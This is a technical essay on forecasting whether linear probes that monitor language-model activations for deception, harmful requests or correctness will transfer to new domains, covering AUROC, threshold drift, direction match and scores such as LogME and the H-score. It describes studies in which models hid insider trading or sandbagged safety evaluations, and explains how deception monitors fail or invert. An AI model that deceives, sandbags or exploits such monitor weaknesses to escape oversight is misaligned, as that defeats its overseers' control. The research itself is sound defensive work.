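# Predicting whether a linear probe will transfer before collecting out-of-domain labels

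## What a transfer forecast has to predict

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property of a text, such as whether a reply is deceptive or a request harmful, from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing that text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so monitoring it with a probe adds very little computation. Developers train the probe on labelled examples from one body of data, the source domain, and then want to use it on another, the target domain, which may differ in topic, length, the kind of deception involved or who wrote the prompts. Probes that score almost perfectly on the source domain sometimes fail on the target. Labelled target examples would show whether a probe transfers, but they are often slow or expensive to get. A transfer forecast is a prediction, made before those labels exist, of how well the probe will perform on the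 target domain.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the activations; in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries. Whoever builds the probe picks one layer, often near the middle, and boils the tokens' lists down to a single vector x for the whole text, for instance by averaging. The probe then computes

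score = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per entry and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the text lies along it. Logistic regression, the usual training method, picks the w and b whose scores, converted to probabilities, best fit the source labels. To turn scores into alarms, the operator adds a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

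As an invented example, suppose that activations have two entries, w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A reply with activations (1.5, 0.5) then scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Suppose also that four deceptive replies score 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1, and five honest ones score 1.0, 0.2, −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive above a random negative. Here the deceptive reply scores higher in 18 of the 20 deceptive–honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negatives higher. With a threshold of 0.3, the probe flags one of the five honest replies and three of the four deceptive ones, so its recall is 75% at a 20% false positive rate. Real monitors are usually set to a false positive rate of 5% or 1%.

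AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out; they add that no threshold is comparable between source and target data. Add 1 to all nine scores above and the AUROC is still 0.90, but three honest replies in five now trip the alarm. Subtract 2 instead, and the alarm never troubles an honest reply and misses three deceptive ones out of four. (Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, make the same point about probes whose underlying model changes.)

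Even without any shift, a probe can have a high AUROC but low recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. If every deceptive reply scores above 98% of honest replies but below the remaining 2%, the AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest replies misses every deceptive one. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a linear probe on one of twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With Llama-2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on that family but caught 0.2% of the prompts at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

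A low AUROC limits how well a probe can work as an alarm. If the alarm has a recall of r at a false positive rate of f, its AUROC must be at least r(1 − f), because every positive it catches scores higher than every negative it doesn't flag. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 can therefore catch at most about 71% of positives at a 1% false positive rate. So a forecast of AUROC can rule out a good alarm, but a high forecast isn't enough to show that the alarm will be good.

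### A mixed record

A forecast is useful because some probes transfer much better than others. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report strong transfer in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or short roleplaying scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold set for 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

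That success does not carry over to every model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used datasets from the same collection and trained a probe on the roleplaying scenarios for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. A forecast based on the earlier result would have been much too high, though the set-ups differ in more than model size, so it is hard to say what caused the drop.

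*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse failure in probes that Google DeepMind was developing to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones, in which the harmful request sits among whole code repositories. With the threshold set beforehand on validation data, a linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses on long attacks to 1.34%, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

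These are error rates at one threshold, so they do not show whether the probe stopped ranking attacks above ordinary prompts or kept that ranking but gave lower scores. A variant that trains its weights the same way but takes the peak of a running average over tokens missed only 1.73% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 13.55% of ordinary long prompts. So the direction probably still carried a good deal of signal, which plain averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted.

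Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) elicited lies from open-weight models in twelve settings, trained detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog). The detectors were language models fine-tuned to answer whether a reply was a lie, not linear probes, so the results are only weak evidence about any particular probe. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types included in training, but on unseen types it was only about 0.70 to 0.75, and more training did not close the gap. Surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability transferred well to another (a model playing chess badly on purpose), whereas training on factual lies did not help with roleplay.

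### Three different questions

"Will it transfer?" can mean at least three things, and the results above already mix two of them.

A frozen probe is the source-trained probe applied to the target domain without any change, and the quantity to forecast is its AUROC on target data. Along with w and b, the layer, the way of combining tokens (the Gemini variants show how much this matters) and any rescaling of the activations must stay fixed. Yoo and Skapars, for instance, rescale target activations with the mean and spread of the source data. Rescaling with target statistics tests a slightly different probe, so forecasters should state which one they mean.

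**Would a refitted probe work?** A refitted probe is a new one trained on labelled target data. Refitting could produce the frozen probe's w, so with ample labels the refitted probe should do at least as well, and it serves as a ceiling. The gap can be wide. When Yoo and Skapars trained on the target data, in a 100-dimensional summary of the activations, the three AUROCs rose from 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations contained information that the source-trained direction missed.

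Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a starker version of this in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain, but probes for plain truth and falsehood fell to about 0.55 on two other sets. One tests sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to please the user. In the other, the prompt asks for the statements of a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies. A probe trained on this last set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. Its training labels run opposite to truth, which helps explain the score. Flipping the probe's sign would recover some of the performance, but one would have to know to flip it. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

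**Will the alarm threshold hold?** This forecast predicts the false positive rate and recall that the old threshold will produce on new data. Tehabsim and colleagues set their linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of curated, harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the collection of prompts. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the rate back to about 5% or lower, but average detection over the attack families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% with Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% with Vicuna. The earlier detection figures had therefore depended on a false positive rate far above the intended 5%.

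*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a probe can rank answers well in a new domain even when its probabilities are inaccurate there. They trained small probes, many of which reduced to linear ones, to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, as well as a probe trained on AIME itself (0.81 against 0.80). But its predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.31 on average, against 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe.

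*Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on the twenty-ninth. The best design, an attention probe, averaged an AUROC of 0.918, down from 0.998 in distribution. But with the threshold left at 0.5, accuracy on one left-out dataset was below 3%.

A forecast should treat these questions separately because the remedies differ. If the frozen probe will fail but a refitted one would work, target labels are worth collecting. If neither will work, labels won't help, and the builder should try another layer or another kind of monitor. If only the threshold will be wrong, harmless target examples may be enough to reset it, though recall may still be low.

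### What the forecaster has to work with

A forecaster with the least information has source labels and nothing from the target domain. High accuracy on the source domain is then weak evidence that the probe will transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) studied probes that estimate a model's uncertainty and found that the advantage raw activations had within a domain narrowed considerably on new datasets. Source labels are more useful when they cover several domains, because the forecaster can then test how well probes transfer between them.

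Unlabelled target activations come next. They require a sample of target text and the ability to run it through the model, and an outside auditor may lack that ability. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a standing dispute in which auditors ask for deeper access to models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy.

When positives are rare, unlabelled data can be used to estimate a probe's false positive rate at a given threshold, but not its recall. If a share p of the texts is positive, the fraction that the probe flags differs from the false positive rate by at most p. For example, if one request in a thousand is an attack, the fraction of ordinary traffic flagged is within 0.1 percentage points of the false positive rate, apart from sampling error.

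A forecaster can also create labelled examples by having a language model write them or label real target texts. Both methods introduce errors. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports results for probes for high-stakes conversations trained on generated text. Their performance depended on which model wrote the text, and more samples did not always improve it. With one model, average AUROC on separate evaluation sets rose from 0.744 with 10 samples to 0.900 with 590. With another, it peaked at 0.867 with 170 samples and then fell to 0.842 as more were added.

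Machine labels have a similar problem. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second pass by GPT-5. In samples of about ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator every time on sycophancy but only 60% of the time on deceptive play in games. A forecast built on such labels partly predicts how often the probe will agree with GPT-5.

A small set of true target labels is the next best thing to full labelling, but it is easy to overestimate how precisely it measures a probe's performance. If a probe catches 18 of 20 deceptive replies, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 68% to 99%. Measuring a low false positive rate takes even more examples. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts and estimated that chance alone could raise a nominal 5% rate to about 9%.

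### Training-free does not mean label-free

Much of the literature that looks relevant is about a different problem, choosing among pretrained models, mostly for images. It uses transferability estimators, which are scores computed from a model's features, and usually from labels, and meant to rank the candidates by how well they will do on a new task. Three well-known estimators, LogME, H-score and LEEP, need labels from the new task, though people often describe them as label-free. A probe forecaster therefore can't compute them on a new domain before collecting labels there.

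LogME, the H-score and LEEP all require target labels. *LogME* (2021) computes how probable the target labels are given the extracted features. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey, defines the H-score using the average features within each target class, and LEEP using the relation between a source classifier's predictions and the target labels. The experiments in *LEEP* (2020) also compute H-scores from the source model's features and the target labels. *LEEP* aims to measure transferability "ideally without training on the target task", but describes that task as a labelled dataset. These methods are therefore training-free but not label-free, since a label-free method would need no labels from the target domain.

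Whether a score needs labels is independent of whether it needs training. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) proposes a score that needs no labels but does need training. The model predicts labels for the target data and trains on those predictions for two epochs, and the score reflects how little its weights moved. Statistics of the activations' shape, such as how many directions the data effectively occupy, need neither. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested several of these statistics across 260 vision models and found that their reliability depends on the architecture and on how the model was trained.

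The table sets the main families of method against the data each needs. "Source labels" includes those already spent on training the probe.

| Family of method | Source labels | Target activations | True target labels | Question it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME, H-score | No | Yes | Yes | Refitted probe |
| LEEP | Yes, through the source classifier | Yes | Yes | Refitted probe |
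| Shape of the target activations | No | Yes | No | Refitted probe |
| Distance between source and target activations | No, source activations only | Yes | No | Frozen probe |
| Comparison of source and target probe directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frozen probe |
| Confidence methods, using the probe's own scores | Yes | Yes | No | Frozen probe, threshold |
| Trial transfers among labelled domains | Yes, from several domains | No | No | Frozen probe, threshold |
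| Test on generated or machine-labelled examples | Yes | Yes, from real or generated text | No, substitutes only | All three |
| Test on a small labelled sample | Yes | Yes | A few | All three |

The last column matters as much as the label columns. In line with earlier work, Kazemi and colleagues judge an estimator by how well it ranks models by their accuracy after fine-tuning on the target. This is close to predicting how well a refitted probe will do, but further from predicting how well a frozen one will. A forecaster with enough target labels to compute LogME can use them to measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The estimator is useful when there are many layers or models to compare and refitting a probe for each would take too long, or when there are too few labels to refit well.

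## What decides whether a frozen probe works on a new domain

A frozen probe can fail on a new domain for two reasons. The activations there may not encode the property linearly, or they may encode it along a different direction from the one the probe learned.

### Direction match times decodability

Suppose for the moment that every target text has a label y, 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much each entry varies from text to text and which entries vary together. Write c for the list of covariances between each entry and the label. The constant b drops out of any correlation, so the correlation between the frozen probe's score and the label is

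r = wᵀc / (√(wᵀΣw) · σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the labels. Now fit the best linear reader of the target labels by least squares. Its direction is v = Σ⁻¹c, which means that c = Σv. Put that into the numerator, multiply top and bottom by √(vᵀΣv), and r splits in two:

r = [wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv))] × [√(vᵀΣv) / σ]

The first bracket is the direction match. It is a cosine between w and v in which a direction counts for more the more the target activations vary along it, and it equals the correlation between the frozen probe's scores and the target reader's scores. In the second bracket, vᵀΣv is the variance of the target reader's scores. Divided by the variance of the labels, it gives the reader's R², the share of label variance that the reader explains. That is the linear decodability (for two classes, the H-score is the same quantity). So

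correlation of score with label = direction match × √(linear decodability)

The identity is exact as long as all the quantities come from the same texts, and it holds for any distribution of scores and any method of finding w. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves the equivalent formula for balanced classes, in terms of signal-to-noise ratios.

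Converting a correlation r into an AUROC requires assumptions. If the classes are balanced and the scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation in each class, the class means are d = 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a frozen probe, r is the match times the square root of the target domain's decodability. If the decodability is 0.81, a match of 0.9 gives r = 0.81 and an AUROC of about 0.97. A match of 0.2 gives r = 0.18 and an AUROC of about 0.60. A match of −0.3 gives r = −0.27 and an AUROC of about 0.35, which means the probe ranks negatives above positives more often than not.

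| Direction match | AUROC if decodability is 0.81 | AUROC if decodability is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (refitted probe) | 0.998 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

An AUROC of 0.76 appears in both columns. In one case, the direction is half right and a refitted probe would be nearly perfect. In the other, the direction is almost as good as it can be, and refitting would gain three points. Only the first case justifies paying for labels, but the frozen probe's AUROC alone doesn't show which case applies. For correlations r between −0.9 and 0.9, 0.5 + 0.56r approximates the exact AUROC to within about 0.03.

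The conversion between AUROC and correlation changes when positives are rare, as they are for most monitors, because correlation depends on how common positives are and AUROC doesn't. The probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a correlation of 0.81 on balanced data. If only 1% of texts are positive, its correlation falls to about 0.26, while its AUROC stays the same. Matches and decodabilities are therefore comparable only between datasets with similar class proportions.

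Yoo and Skapars published both of the AUROCs that the identity requires. On sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), their frozen probe scored 0.606 and a refitted one scored 0.869. Converting these scores back to correlations gives 0.19 and 0.62, which imply a decodability of about 0.39 and a direction match of about 0.30. The same calculation gives direction matches of roughly 0.48 and 0.85 for their two insider-trading sets. These are estimates because they depend on the Gaussian assumption and the refitted probe used only a 100-dimensional summary of the activations.

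### Why the plain cosine misleads

Most comparisons of probes use the ordinary cosine between weight vectors, which leaves out the covariance Σ. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 1 and 0.01, and that the frozen and target directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the frozen probe appears to point the wrong way. The covariance-weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The directions differ only in the sign of their weight on the second entry, which varies so little that the first entry produces nearly all the differences in score.

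Ying and colleagues found the same effect in real activations. Their ten datasets all concern truth or lying. Five contain statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethics. For the sycophancy set, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to learn which answer it gave unprompted. They then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its own answer for the user's, as Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. The matching honest example has the same question and biography, but the user favours the answer the model had already given. The other four sets are the "expectation-inverted" set, in which the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, and three deception benchmarks (roleplay, insider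 trading and sandbagging).

The main experiments used logistic regression on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply. The researchers repeated the key ones on four smaller Llama and Qwen models. For each domain pair they trained a probe A on one set and a probe B on the other, and computed

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

with Σ taken from B's domain. They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It is the direction match, except that logistic regression supplies the target direction instead of least squares. Plotted against probe A's AUROC on B's domain, it gave a straight line with an R² of 0.98. (This R² measures the fit of a line through domain pairs and has nothing to do with decodability.) The ordinary cosine managed 0.56. The activations varied along fewer than 100 effective directions out of 8,192, so most of each weight vector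 was like the second entry in the example above.

The near-chance scores on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying come from low match. By the conversion above, an AUROC of 0.55 where a refitted probe exceeds 0.95 implies a match of at most about 0.12. The expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary truth corresponds to a correlation of −0.38. High decodability can't make this correlation positive, because decodability only scales it.

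Part of the mismatch on sycophancy arose in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. More strongly regularised probes trained on four of the kinds of ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the assistant version. The match therefore depends on the model as well as the two domains, and a later update can lower it again by rotating the activations while the probe stays fixed.

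A model can have a shared direction even when the match is poor. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. The first five directions were mutually orthogonal, and each classified well across domains. Two probes can therefore both work even if their ordinary cosine is zero. With a single source domain, many directions fit the labels, only some of which transfer, and the training method determines which one the probe learns.

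### A near-perfect fit that needs the labels

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the measurement under eight conditions, varying the layer, the model and the subject. Their 24 datasets cover truthfulness, gender classification and standard language tasks such as sentiment. The Mahalanobis cosine fitted AUROC with an R² between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine.

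The identity explains why the fit can be so tight. The correlation is the match multiplied by √R², so if every target domain has about the same decodability, the correlation is proportional to the match. AUROC is close to linear in the correlation, so all the domain pairs fall near one line. If decodability varies, each target domain has its own line, with a slope of about 0.56 × √R². Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte produced this pattern in simulated data with weakly separated classes, where the overall fit dropped to 0.67. Simulated class imbalance lowered the fit to 0.84. On the real data, the fit fell to 0.79 when the target direction came from a difference of class means.

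Their evidence that decodability was uniformly high is the Fisher distance, the largest separation between class means that any linear score can achieve, measured in units of the within-class spread. It exceeded 20 on every dataset, which converts to a decodability above 0.99. But they computed it on the same half of the data they had used to fit the target direction. That half held about 2,000 texts at most, and each text had at least 3,584 activation entries. With more entries than texts, least squares can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. On fresh texts, the refitted probes scored above 0.95, which guarantees a decodability of only about 0.57. The true values may well be much higher, but the Fisher distances don't show that.

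This also changes how to read the headline result. If the target reader reproduces its training labels perfectly, its scores are the labels, and the direction match is then simply the frozen probe's correlation with those labels. A plot of match on one half of the target data against AUROC on the other half comes close to comparing the frozen probe's performance on two random halves of one dataset. High agreement is what one would expect. (The equality is approximate here because the experiments used logistic regression, though cosines from the two kinds of target direction correlated above 0.99.)

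Either way, the second direction comes from target labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine can help diagnose a transfer that someone can already measure, but it can't forecast one. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that the method requires labelled target data, though it doesn't require retraining the candidate probe. Anyone with that data can compute the frozen probe's AUROC in one line of code. The cosine is still useful afterwards because, together with the refitted probe's performance, it shows whether a poor transfer is due to the direction or the activations.

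### Orthogonal directions and class means

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the ordinary cosine. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven question sets: three of factual recall, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematics. The main results are for Qwen-2.5-7B, and those for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Probes transferred among the factual sets and mostly failed elsewhere. Most cosines were below 0.5. The one pair above 0.7, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (both general knowledge), was among those that transferred well.

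Azizian and colleagues found that, across domain pairs, the cosine correlated at r = 0.59 with how the frozen probe's AUROC compared with that of a probe trained on the target set. That is an R² of 0.35, while Ying and colleagues report an R² of 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. However, Ying and colleagues predicted the frozen probe's AUROC itself, not its gap from a refitted probe's, so these figures don't show that one group's probes were more predictable than the other's.

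Azizian and colleagues treat the geometry as the cause of the failures. An R² of 0.35 is weak support for that, and a low ordinary cosine is compatible with a good match. Their better argument doesn't depend on cosines. They took the directions learned on six tasks and used labels from the seventh to find the best weighted combination. This still performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, so the direction needed for that task lay at least partly outside the span of the other six. A single probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Ying and colleagues also found that joint training works. The two groups disagree about whether to call this one notion of truth or several, but both sets of results imply for forecasting that including the target domain in training is what helps, and that requires target labels.

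Other researchers compare class means instead of trained weights. In each domain, they subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives, then take the cosine between the two differences. Let δ be the difference in the target domain. A frozen direction w of length 1 separates the target classes by w·δ/s spreads, where s is the within-class spread of its scores. If w is the source domain's class-mean direction, w·δ is the cosine times the length of δ. The cosine's sign therefore shows whether that probe scores target positives higher than negatives on average, but its size means little unless we also know how long δ is relative to s. If δ is 20 times as long as s, a probe with a cosine of 0.1 separates the classes by two spreads and has an AUROC of 0.92.

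In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed class-mean directions for correct and incorrect answers on ARC-Challenge (school science), biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17. They infer that models represent different kinds of correctness in separate subspaces, and that this explains which directions transfer.

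Their own transfer results don't fit that explanation well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, every pair of directions had an absolute cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing answers by the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 percentage points over choosing the answer the model rated most probable, while the direction computed from biology questions gave no improvement. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction gained 4.8 points and TruthfulQA's own direction gained 41.5. So transfer was excellent in one case and poor in the other, though the cosine was near zero in both. Noise probably contributed to the low cosines, since MMLU supplied only 10 to 30 examples per subject, and a direction estimated from so few texts in 1,536 dimensions will have a low cosine with almost anything.

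Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested whether such a separation survives a change of coordinates, using probes for unanswerable questions in six open-weight models. The questions were unanswerable because a mathematics problem omitted a quantity, a passage omitted the answer, or nobody knows the answer. With directions computed from raw class means, the "nobody knows" direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the other two than those two were from each other, in all six models. After the researchers rescaled the activations by their covariance, this extra separation was not statistically clear in any model, and it significantly reversed in three.

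The same experiments show one way a bad match arises. A probe trained on SelfAware, a collection of answerable questions and questions nobody can answer, scored about 0.995 on its own data but between 0.46 and 0.57 on mathematics problems with missing information. A simple word-count classifier also separated SelfAware's two classes, with an AUROC of 0.94, because the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer to the mathematics problems rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the models. In those models, at least, differences in wording seem to have shifted the probe's direction away from the signal the two datasets share. The word-count test needs only the source data, and a high score is a reason to expect worse transfer.

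The choice of layer also affects transfer. Kamiński and colleagues picked the layer with the best average AUROC within datasets. When they added two datasets, the best layer changed in three models, and the range of transfer scores between mathematics and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, widened from 0.66–0.94 to 0.38–0.94. Choosing layers by their within-dataset performance had led to layers where the probe directions differed between datasets.

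### Two labellings of the same data

Neither factor in the identity can be computed from unlabelled target data alone, because both contain v, which depends on the labels. Using a different statistic does not solve this. If a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.9 on a target domain, swapping every target label reverses the sign of v and lowers the AUROC to 0.1. The source data and target activations stay the same, so any forecast computed from them also stays the same, and it must be off by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases.

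Swapping is the extreme case, but one could label the same texts according to any other direction along which they vary. Decodability would stay high, and the match could be made as close or as poor as one likes. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), a theoretical paper, gives an example in which source and target data differ only in how the target is labelled, so no amount of labelled source and unlabelled target data can settle which of two axes a classifier should use. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point in a related setting, where extra inputs help estimate the distribution of the features more precisely but don't reveal which labelling produced them.

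*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that identifying an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy requires an assumption about the shift that determines how likely each target input is to be positive, even when the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution are known perfectly. Two common assumptions do this. Under covariate shift, a given activation is as likely to be positive in the target domain as in the source. Under label shift, positives have the same distribution of activations in both domains, as do negatives, and only their proportions change.

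The label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions can lead to different estimates from the same data. In a version of Garg and colleagues' example with invented numbers, negatives in the source domain score around −1 and positives around +1, each with a spread of 1, and the classes are balanced. The unlabelled target scores form the same two humps, but with 90% of the weight on the lower one. Under label shift, the target domain is 10% positive and the AUROC stays at 0.92. Under covariate shift, it is about 28% positive and the AUROC is about 0.89. The AUROC forecasts are close because, under both assumptions, a higher score still means the property is more likely to be present. But the estimates of the share of positives differ almost threefold, and the target scores give no way to choose between them.

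So every label-free forecast assumes, explicitly or not, some relationship between the labels and the activations. Such an assumption is often reasonable, since nobody expects "deceptive" to mean "honest" in the next dataset. Garg and colleagues proved an impossibility result but also proposed an estimator that worked well on many image and text benchmarks. With deception probes, though, the labels can reverse. Someone who wants to catch false statements would flip every label in Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set. Both labellings are defensible, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.28 under one has 0.72 under the other.

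Probes can also invert when the label's definition stays the same. In five open-weight Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the roleplaying scenarios had AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Refitted probes had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on the same data, which implies a direction match between about −0.4 and −0.7. The cause is unclear. The roleplay replies are free-form and the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have learned stylistic features that happen to go with opposite labels in the two datasets.

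One of the five models was Llama-3.1-8B, for which Yoo and Skapars found an AUROC of 0.606 on the same kind of transfer. For this model, the sign of the match seems to have depended on details of the set-up, so a forecaster can't assume that a published result for the same model and pair of domains will hold in a slightly different pipeline.

Kamiński and colleagues also found inversion. They applied probes trained on single unanswerable questions to conversations in which the user reveals the needed information turn by turn. At the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the frozen probes classified the model as having enough information one or two turns too early.

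Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that future work could find the target direction without labels, using methods such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. This consistency requirement replaces the labels with an assumption about what truth looks like in the activations. The two-labellings argument still applies, because the requirement is met equally well if "true" and "false" are swapped. It could therefore give at best the size of the match, but not its sign.

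A few true labels are enough to tell whether a probe is inverted when the inversion is strong. Suppose the AUROC is known to be either 0.2 or 0.8. A forecaster can label eleven random positives and eleven random negatives, pair them off, and check whether the positive scores higher in most pairs. This picks the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. Most of the work is finding eleven positives, which is easy in a benchmark but can be very hard in ordinary traffic.

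## Computing LogME, H-score and LEEP for a probe

A probe builder who has labelled some target texts can compute LogME, the H-score and LEEP from stored activations for every layer, usually in seconds. LogME and the H-score estimate how well a refitted probe would do. LEEP uses the frozen probe's outputs, but it doesn't predict the frozen probe's performance, because inverting the probe's predictions leaves the score unchanged.

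### The H-score

Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, wanted to know how well a linear layer on top of fixed features could predict new labels, without fitting that layer. Their score is

H = trace(Σ⁻¹B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, as before. B is the covariance matrix after replacing each text's activations with its class average. H is high when the class averages lie far apart relative to how much the activations vary in those directions.

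With two classes, H is exactly the R² of the best linear reader. Let p be the share of positives and δ the difference between the class averages. Then B = p(1 − p)δδᵀ, so

H = p(1 − p) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

For a least-squares probe, the covariances between the activations and the label are c = p(1 − p)δ, and the label's variance is p(1 − p). The probe's R² is cᵀΣ⁻¹c divided by that variance, which equals the H-score. For example, suppose there is a single activation entry, the classes are balanced, their means are 2 apart, and the variance within each class is 1. The total variance is 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so H = 0.25 × 4 / 2 = 0.5. If the scores are Gaussian, a refitted probe would have an AUROC of 0.92.

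Bao and colleagues derived the formula differently, by approximating the lowest log-loss that any classifier on the features could achieve, assuming that features and labels are only weakly related. That assumption is poor for a property that a probe can predict almost perfectly. *PACTran* (2022), which proposes a rival score, objects that the H-score is optimal only for least squares, an objective that classifiers rarely use. Neither problem affects the R² interpretation for a two-class probe, because it is an algebraic identity. Bao and colleagues also note that their own interpretation holds exactly only when the retrained layers are linear, a condition that a refitted linear probe meets but fine-tuning a whole network does not.

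The difficult part is estimating Σ. Even with random labels, a least-squares fit with D activation entries and n texts has an expected R² of D/(n − 1) when D is smaller than n − 1. With 8,192 entries and 20,000 labelled texts, that is 0.41. When D is at least n − 1, as in most probe datasets, the fit is generally perfect, so H = 1 for every layer and every labelling.

Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, showed how much damage this does. On simulated data with 1,000 features, the H-score from small samples was up to about 75 times its value on a million samples. Their remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

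Σₐ = (1 − a)Σ + a·s²·I  and  Hₐ = trace(Σₐ⁻¹(1 − a)B)

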